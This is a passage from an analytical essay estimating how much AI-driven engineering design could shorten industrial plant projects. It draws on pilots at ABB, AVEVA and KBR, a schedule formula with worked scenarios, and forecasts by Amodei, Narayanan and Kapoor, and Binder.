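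| Complex engineering simulations | Weeks | 24 hours | S&P Global |
| Finding and reading information in documents | Over 15 minutes | A few minutes (expected) | NVIDIA |
| Preparing a contractor's proposal | Not given | 20–40% fewer hours | Roland Berger |

ABB's result is the best documented. A plant's designers describe in prose how the controls should behave, for example that acid may flow into a reactor only while the level is between 20% and 90%. A control engineer then chooses software blocks for the sensors and valves and connects them. ABB's tool uses a language model to do this one section at a time. Koziolek and colleagues say a mid-sized plant may need ten control engineers for more than a year, so the potential saving is large.

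The researchers tried the tool on 65 test cases, and it made 98.6% of the connections for the control strategies correctly. But a typical diagram has many connections. Their main example has 32, and if each had the same independent chance of error, more than a third of diagrams that size would contain at least one mistake. Someone therefore has to test every diagram, and the baseline of one to two hours doesn't include testing. The researchers used GPT-5, and newer models would probably make fewer errors.

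Pipe routing has been harder to automate. The designer enters a pipe's start and end points, the obstacles and the rules, and AVEVA's tool proposes a route. In AP Consultoria's pilot, which had over 9,000 obstacles, about a third of the routes needed little or no work from a designer, and about half were free of clashes. If the 12% saving applied to all of the pilot's roughly 400 hours, it would be about 48 hours. AP also claims that its tool for pipe supports cut "project time" by 28%, but doesn't say on which project or what it counted. The Italian contractor Tecnimont tested AVEVA's tools in the first half of 2026 and found the pipe router usable only in simplified scenarios.

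A few months later, Schweidtmann's agents routed the pipes for an entire ammonia plant, so that conclusion may already be out of date. Layout was still their most expensive task because it needed the most attempts. Together, layout and the work that followed from it accounted for 40% of the design cost.

Contractors are also using AI to search and check documents. *GraphRAG for Engineering Diagrams* (Alimin and Schweidtmann, 2026) describes converting piping and instrumentation diagrams into a network of linked items so that engineers can ask questions about them in plain language. ENR's *Worley, Bloomfire Deploy AI Platform for Industrial Project Clients* describes a tool that finds past design decisions and lessons learned, some of which would otherwise be lost when experienced engineers retire.

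In 2025, KBR, a US contractor, tested an application for checking and approving documents, and it planned to extend its use project by project in 2026. A very large project can have tens of thousands of documents. KBR says, without giving figures, that sending out fewer documents with mistakes reduces the rounds of review and shortens the schedule. An executive at Kent, another contractor, makes a similar case for AI review with human validation (Waters, *Autonomous AI review to accelerate first production*).

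None of these companies reports that a plant started up earlier because of AI. It is too soon for that, since a 42-month contract signed in mid-2025 would run until the end of 2028. A contractor could already have announced that the engineering on a real project finished months ahead of plan, but none of them gives an example of this. According to Global Construction Review's *How Bechtel's going big with AI and automation*, Bechtel appointed an executive in 2026 to bring AI and robotics into its projects, and its approach is to run pilots on live projects before expanding what works. Schweidtmann and Demeyer say that early industrial pilots point to much faster design iterations, but the details are confidential, and Demeyer, who ran the pilots, founded a company that is developing commercial software for this work.

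Schweidtmann and Demeyer point out that contractors' revenue often depends on engineering hours, so contractors may also have mixed feelings about reducing them. If AI halves the hours, a contractor paid by the hour loses income, while one with a fixed price can keep the savings. Either way, the owner may not get the plant sooner unless the contract rewards an earlier finish.

### CII's RT-432

According to CII's *Streamlining and improving the efficiency of Front End Planning*, research team RT-432 is now studying whether AI could make front-end planning quicker without leaving anything out, because CII's members often lack the time and people to carry it out in full. The team is supposed to produce a new set of planning tools to replace CII's current ones, along with case studies and examples of where AI helps. It may also look again at the gates. Its instructions rule out a simplified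 version of the process.

The team's chair comes from Chevron and its vice chair from the engineering firm Hatch. Other members come from ExxonMobil, Shell, Technip Energies and Wood, so the team should have plenty of projects to try the tools on. CII lists expected outcomes but no results so far.

If owners skip planning because they run out of hours, AI may improve the plans more than it shortens the schedule. Suppose a team has a year before the gate and normally completes 70% of the planning it should do. With AI, it might complete all of it but still take the full year. The owner would benefit if better definition does reduce cost.

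### What still waits for people

In the United States, licensing laws generally require a qualified engineer to take "responsible charge" of a design, which means directing and checking the work before signing it. According to Messner, the American Society of Civil Engineers insisted in 2005 that design work sent abroad must comply with those laws. The same principle applies to drawings from an AI agent, so the engineer who signs them needs to know that they are right, even if someone or something else drew them.

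If a large project had 20,000 documents and an engineer needed an hour to review each one, 20 reviewers would need six months, even if AI produced every document overnight. If checking software cut the review time to 15 minutes per document, they would need about six weeks.

Schweidtmann and Demeyer expect agents to take over more of the checking as evidence grows that they do it at least as well, within limits that regulators and operators accept. They advise caution in the meantime because programmers can often withdraw a faulty software release in minutes, whereas a workshop may have already built a wrongly specified vessel by the time someone finds the error. They also don't consider a reviewing agent independent if it runs on the same model as the designing agent, since both may make the same mistake.

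Hazard studies also need a human team. Schweidtmann's agents drafted possible faults, consequences and safeguards, but every entry remains a proposal until the team accepts it.

An owner building a real ammonia plant would probably license the process, so the agents would need the licensor's confidential reactor data as well as the usual vendor data. The agents could use this data within minutes of receiving it, but the licensor and vendors may not send it until the owner signs a contract or issues a purchase order.

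The owner also has decisions to make. In the ammonia test, the agents left it to a person to decide whether to allow two exceptions to the layout rules, and the design passed all the checks for its basic stage only after Schweidtmann accepted them. Schweidtmann was on hand to answer, but in a large company a similar question might have to go through the operations department, the insurer and a monthly meeting.

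Automation could eventually make experienced reviewers harder to find. Schweidtmann and Demeyer note that junior engineers learn much of their job by doing routine checks and transferring data, the work that AI agents are most likely to take over. Owners and contractors already have too few mid-career engineers. If recruits no longer learn by checking drawings, companies will need another way to train the people who sign them.

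## What the cases share, and how much time nearly free design labour would remove

Even if software designs a plant overnight, people still have to review it, permit it, pay for it and build it. The cases differ a good deal in how long that takes and in how much of the project is design:

| Case | Design's share of cost | Design's share of elapsed time | What else the project waited for |
|---|---|---|---|
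| Winnipeg sewage works | Not published | 26% of a planned 54 months | Bids, submittals, equipment, construction |
| Refinery such as Duqm | 15–20% (typical of custom plants) | 13–28% of a 42-month contract (engineering lead only) | Finance, vendor data, long-lead equipment |
| Ichthys LNG | About 8% (typical of LNG) | 21% of 121 months (FEED only) | Permits, bids, gas buyers, construction |
| LNG Canada | About 8% (typical of LNG) | At most 19% of the 81 months after FID | A partner with gas, gas buyers, construction |
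| San Juan carbon capture study | 0.6% (FEED only) | At most 44% of 35.5 months | A gas analysis, an investor's money |
| Copper mine | 0.8–2.6% (studies only) | Not published | Drilling, laboratory tests, environmental surveys |
| Sabine Pass Trains 3 and 4 (copied design) | Probably below 8% | Unknown, but copying saved no months after FID | Ground preparation, equipment, crews |

These percentages aren't directly comparable, because some cover all the engineering and others only part of it. In several of the cases, something other than design took longer than the design. Ichthys's environmental permits took longer than its FEED, and San Juan's engineers waited longer for a gas analysis than they planned to spend on the main design work. LNG Canada's owners held their main permits for 28 months before they decided to build.

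### Size, novelty and standard equipment

Design takes a smaller share of the cost on bigger projects, because a small job needs many of the same documents and meetings as a large one. Its share of the time also falls with size, up to a point. On the largest plants, equipment deliveries and years of construction take up most of the schedule. The owner of a pump station may therefore gain proportionally more from free design than the owner of a refinery.

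A custom process plant needs more engineering than one made of standard equipment, but engineering isn't necessarily a larger share of its cost. Engineering was probably only 5 to 9% of the cost of Prelude, one of the most unusual plants ever built, because Prelude was also very expensive to build. Novelty also lengthens the front end, but much of the extra time goes on finding out how the process behaves. The pilot plant proposed for Sherman, for example, would run for up to two years. Design labour can therefore take up a smaller share of the front end in a new kind of plant.

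Standard equipment cuts engineering to perhaps 2% of total cost, but the time it saves depends on what else the owner has standardised. Industrial gas suppliers get through the front end quickly partly because they have permanent teams and agreed supply terms, whereas Cheniere's first copied liquefaction trains took about as long after the final investment decision as the originals.

### The calculation

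For a rough estimate of the time that free design would save, we can divide a project into three periods that follow one another:

T = F + X + B

T is the total time, F is the front end, X is the engineering lead after FID, and B is the rest, from the start of construction to start-up. Let *a* be the fraction of F in which the project is waiting for design labour and nothing else, and *b* the same fraction of X. If design labour took no time, the share of the schedule that would disappear is:

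(aF + bX) / T

B isn't in the numerator because designers who are still working during construction usually work alongside the crews.

Suppose the front end takes 30 months, the engineering lead 6 and the rest 42, for a total of 78 months. The result depends on the two fractions:

| *a* | *b* | Months removed from F | Months removed from X | Total removed | Share of 78 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
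| 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.5 | 3 | 10.5 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 15 | 4.2 | 19.2 | 25% |
| 1 | 1 | 30 | 6 | 36 | 46% |

The 46% is an upper limit that no real project could reach by speeding up design, because soil tests, bids, permits and board meetings would also have to take no time. Most of the uncertainty comes from *a*. Raising *a* by 0.1 removes another three months, while raising *b* by 0.1 removes less than three weeks.

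We can replace some of these inputs with figures from the cases. Khurshid's typical percentages for a refinery give 11 months for the feasibility and concept studies, 11 for FEED, 12 for tendering and 45 for the EPC contract. That makes F 34 months and the total 79 (excluding the year in which the contractor repairs defects), which is very close to the illustration. If engineering takes 16 months, as in Baron's schedule, the lead is about 6 months when building starts with 35% of the design finished, and about 12 months when it starts with 74%.

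The only detailed evidence on *a* comes from San Juan, where periods of mostly design work made up 44% of the study. Applying that to the refinery's 22 months of studies and FEED, and counting none of the tendering as design, gives just under 10 months, so *a* is about 0.28. For Ichthys, finishing the FEED on time might have brought FID forward by seven of the 40 months between the choice of site and FID, so *a* is about 0.18. Nobody has published a measurement of *b*. The table uses 0.5 throughout:

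| Case | F | X | B | *a* | Months removed | Share of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery, early start on site | 34 | 6 | 39 | 0.28 | 12.5 | 16% |
| Refinery, cautious start on site | 34 | 12 | 33 | 0.28 | 15.5 | 20% |
| Ichthys | 40 | 15 | 66 | 0.18 | 14.7 | 12% |
| Winnipeg plan | – | 14 | 40 | – | 7 | 13% |

(The 15 months for Ichthys is borrowed from LNG Canada, where it was the upper limit. Winnipeg's 14 months cover preliminary and detailed design, and the plan doesn't give an FID.)

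These results run from 12 to 20%, so the cases fit the 13% scenario best and give some support to a figure between 13% and 25%. They aren't independent measurements, because both refinery rows depend on one study in New Mexico that was unusually short of money, and every row depends on a judgement about *b*. The saving at Ichthys would fall to 6% if *b* were zero, and the cautious refinery owner would save 27% if it were 1.

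The first copies at Sabine Pass suggest that *b* could be low. But Bechtel had little reason to issue drawings faster than its crews could use them, so the copies don't show what an owner in a hurry could do.

The formula also leaves out any second chain of tasks running in parallel. In the 78-month illustration, the engineering lead and construction together take 48 months after FID. If the owner orders a compressor at FID and the plant cannot start up until 46 months later, faster drafting can save at most two of those 48 months, but the formula would still subtract three in the 13% scenario.

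### Fewer mistakes, earlier orders and more factory work

Free design could also shorten the period B, which the formula holds fixed, by preventing late and faulty drawings. Mishra reports that engineering on onshore projects runs about 50% late on average. A routine project finishes three to six months late. If late drawings caused all of that delay and faster design prevented it, a project planned at 78 months would finish on time instead of taking 81 to 84. That saving would be in addition to the months removed from the plan.

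It is less clear how much of the delay good drawings would prevent. The National Research Council's *The Elements of Project System Excellence* (2002) reports that four in five projects fell short of at least one promised result, but that only 2% of those that had completed their front-end work failed to deliver. It attributes almost all problems in the field to work the team failed to do up front, not to detailed design. If that is right, an owner with free engineers should put most of them to work before FID. The 20-point gap in cost growth that Yussef and colleagues found between mature and immature FEED packages supports the same conclusion.

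But two in a hundred seems too good a record to take at face value. Companies that complete their front-end work are presumably better run in other ways, and in IPA's recent data even projects with a Fair rating slipped by 25%. Free engineering hours would probably reduce slip by a few months on a typical project, but they are unlikely to eliminate it.

Faster process design would also let the owner order long-lead equipment sooner, but the formula may already include that benefit, because a shorter front end brings forward FID and every order placed then. Faster design saves additional time only if the owner orders the equipment, and pays a deposit, before FID.

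The largest possible reduction in B comes from designing plants for assembly in a factory. A module leaves the workshop with its pipes, cables and steel already in place, so designers have to finish the designs for all of these together, and earlier than they would for a plant built on site. They also have to check that the module can travel by road and that a crane can lift it. Free design labour would remove the cost of this extra work and make it easier to compare a modular plant with a conventional one. A saving of six months, half the saving Chart estimates for mid-sized LNG plants, seems a reasonable guess.

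In the 13% scenario, the owner would save 10.5 months by the formula, three to six from less slip and six from factory assembly. That adds up to 19.5 to 22.5 months, or about a quarter of the time the project would otherwise have taken. This total is generous because it assumes that late drawings caused all the slip, and because factory assembly leaves fewer site problems for better drawings to prevent.

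B can be much shorter on simpler projects. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) gives the example of Tesla's car factory in Shanghai, which took 168 days to build, although most factories take one to two years. A car factory is largely a big flat building full of machines that Tesla could install side by side, and it needs no refrigeration compressors or 889 km pipeline. Still, the example shows that a large project doesn't have to take 42 months to build.

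### More projects at once

The calculation so far concerns how long one project takes. Cheap design could have a much larger effect on how many projects go ahead at the same time.

A contractor with 1,000 engineers can design two $2 billion plants every three years if each plant needs 1,500 staff-years of engineering. If AI did 90% of the work, the same engineers could design 20 in the same time. Each plant would still take 67.5 months under the 13% scenario, only 10.5 months less than before.

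The number of projects under way equals the number started per year multiplied by the years each one takes. At present, 0.67 starts a year at 6.5 years each gives about four projects. With AI, 6.7 starts a year at 5.6 years each would give about 37. A tenfold increase in design capacity would therefore need roughly nine times as many compressors on order, crews on site and applications with the regulators.

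This matters most for understaffed owners with good projects waiting for a team, and for owners with a series of similar projects, like ExxonMobil in Guyana. An owner with one plant to build and a full team would notice little difference.

The extra projects could also slow each other down. For example, if a factory makes 20 large compressors a year and has 30 on order, a new customer waits 18 months. If orders then rise 25%, from 20 a year to 25, while output stays the same, after two years there will be 40 machines on order and the wait will be 24 months. Equipment buyers have seen the same increase since the pandemic. For a project that is waiting on its compressor, the extra six months would cancel more than half of the 10.5 months saved by free design. Nine times as many orders would lengthen the wait much more.

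Such queues can shrink in principle. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) puts the time to make a power transformer at three months, though buyers wait years for one. Most of the wait is for earlier orders to be filled, so more factories would shorten it a great deal. However, Mishra's suppliers are not investing in more capacity. They may want to see several years of extra orders first, because a new factory is a poor investment if the boom ends before it opens.

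Construction crews are scarce too. Work on Trains 3 and 4 at Sabine Pass had to wait for workers to finish Trains 1 and 2, even though all four had the same owner and site. If cheap design doubled the number of plants under construction along the same coast, the industry would need more crews, and training a pipe welder takes years. For some time, nearly free design could therefore increase the total number of plants built without shortening the average project.

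### What writers on AI expect

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the economic idea of marginal returns to think about limits like these. An air force that is short of planes gains little from more pilots. Similarly, a project gains little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. Amodei lists five things that can be in short supply or set the pace: the speed of the outside world, data, the inherent unpredictability of some systems, constraints from humans, and the laws of physics.

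Most of these limits appear in the cases. Contractors in Nigeria spent 18 months loading a swamp with rock. San Juan lacked data, and so would anyone trying to predict how a new solvent degrades. The human constraints include Ichthys's permits and LNG Canada's missing partner. Amodei concludes that a major project may have a minimum duration that more intelligence can't reduce. In the formula, that minimum is T − aF − bX, or 67.5 months in the 13% scenario.

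The formula also shows that returns diminish quickly as design gets faster. Amodei imagines AI that works at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the 13% scenario, the project waits 10.5 months for design labour. Ten times the speed would cut that wait to about one month, and a hundred times would cut it to about three days, so the second tenfold increase would save less than a month. Amodei made a similar point in an interview quoted in *Dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, where he doubted that a "Machine God" would be much more effective at some tasks than 100 million geniuses.

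Amodei nonetheless predicts that intelligence will find ways around the other limits over time, for example by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals, or by helping to improve the clinical trial system. For process plants, this would mean that *a* and *b* describe only the early years, and that B and the waits in F would shrink later. Amodei runs a company that sells AI, and the essay's detailed estimates are about biology, not construction. He expects faster progress in biology partly because many discoveries are independent, so researchers can pursue them in parallel. The plants in a portfolio can also be built in parallel, but most of the steps in building a single plant can't.

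Readers have criticised the essay from both sides. *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress on the grounds that institutional and legal constraints are tighter than Amodei thinks. A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that anyone can be confident that most of these bottlenecks can't be sped up or avoided. The front-end cases support the blog's view, at least for now, since permits and partners took longer than almost any of the engineering work. The commenter's view is better supported in construction, where some owners already build far faster than others.

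The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place more weight on how slowly organisations change. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* divides the path from a new capability to its effects into four stages: a method works, someone turns it into a product, early users adopt it, and organisations adapt. Engineering AI is at several of these stages at once. The $255 ammonia plant design demonstrates a method, AVEVA sells a product, and KBR is an early user. Few companies have reached the last stage, which could mean, for example, contracts that pay engineers for an early finish instead of for their hours.

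*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor) argues that better capabilities won't remove the barriers in the later stages. Its example is air traffic control, which still depends on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious cost. The move to low-wage design offices partly supports this argument, because it cut engineering costs far more often than it shortened projects.

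Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about when the savings arrive, whereas the formula assumes that design labour is already nearly free and everyone uses it. Slow adoption would delay the saving without making it smaller, and even 10.5 months off a 78-month schedule is worth having. But *a* could also stay low permanently if regulators and boards take as long to review a perfect package as an ordinary one. Narayanan and Kapoor don't estimate durations for industrial projects, so their argument is compatible with almost any result up to the 46% ceiling.

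Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, reach a related conclusion about whole economies, where "weak links", the necessary tasks that stay slow after others become fast, limit growth from automation. Their numbers are preliminary, but a project schedule illustrates the principle clearly. If AI made design infinitely fast, the 78-month project would take 67.5 months in the 13% scenario and 42 months at the ceiling. The project would be 1.16 times as fast in the scenario and at most 1.86 times as fast.

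Binder makes the most dramatic forecast, that physical output could double in about a year if AI and robots did all the work. The estimate uses US government tables of what each industry buys from the others to work out how fast the country's factories and machines could reproduce themselves. Binder says the result is in line with earlier estimates that assume full automation, including the one in *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), written for the research group Forethought.

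Most of the difference from the 13% scenario comes from the assumptions. Binder assumes that robots do the physical work as well as the design, that they build a factory in three to six months, and that regulatory and administrative time is zero. Binder also excludes queues for equipment because they reflect a backlog, not the time needed to make the machine. This leaves physical minimums, such as the time for concrete to harden and furnace linings to cure. In the formula, Binder removes nearly all of F and X and cuts B by about 90%, and free design could achieve only part of that.

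It is worth asking what happens to Binder's forecast if plants remain slow to build. The first part of the series includes growth rates for different construction delays, which convert to the following doubling times (with no delay for equipment):

| Average delay before a structure is useful | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| 6 months | 0.68 | 12 months |
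| 1 year | 0.60 | 14 months |
| 2 years | 0.49 | 17 months |

Binder counts the delay as about half the construction time, because the owner buys materials throughout the build and the last ones wait only briefly. A plant that takes 42 months to build therefore has an average delay of 21 months, and with that delay the economy would double in roughly 16 months. So slow construction wouldn't prevent very fast growth in this model if robots could do all the work and there were enough of them.

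The front end would matter even less in the model, because it ties up only 3 to 5% of the capital and owners could start more projects earlier. In practice, owners would struggle to do this, because if the economy doubled every year, it would grow almost sixfold during a 30-month front end, and the market study from the first month would be useless by FID. Fast design would be much more valuable in that economy than it is now, because it would let owners decide later.

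Delays have a bigger effect on the first few years. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how long it would take to double energy production, starting from today's mix of industries. With an average delay of half a year and half of output reinvested, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. With an average delay of a year, the first doubling takes 5.6 to 6.7 years, depending on how much people save. Equipment could also be scarce at the start, as with the compressor queue but on a national scale. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) predicts that investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, and that prices of physical goods would rise at first.

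Binder argues that places with strict rules would lose business to places without them, so a ban in one state would move factories to a neighbouring one. That may be true of a robot factory, which can be built almost anywhere. But Ichthys had to be within reach of a particular gas field, and a copper mine has to be where the copper is, so their owners have less freedom to choose a regulator.

Binder also points out that if humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. This is a good argument about the number of projects, since the same experienced engineers could cover 20 times as many plants if they had to check only a twentieth of the work. But each plant would still have to wait for its check, and the argument gives no reason to expect a shorter wait.

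Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) says that hardly anyone estimates how long AI would take to develop a particular technology. It recommends choosing one technology, stating what the AI can do, and then working out the time and resources required. The only public example Epoch AI could think of is another piece of work by Binder, on a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labour could double in a matter of weeks. The formula takes a similar approach to ordinary plants, assuming AI that can design but can't build.

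The formula can't account for the time saved by that solar system, which comes from building a different kind of plant. With nearly free design, an owner could compare many more kinds of plant and choose one with few machines that have long delivery times, little site work and a quick permitting process. An owner who wants electricity may well be able to install thousands of identical panels instead of building a gas-fired power station, but one who wants to export gas from a field off Darwin still needs compressors, tanks and a jetty.
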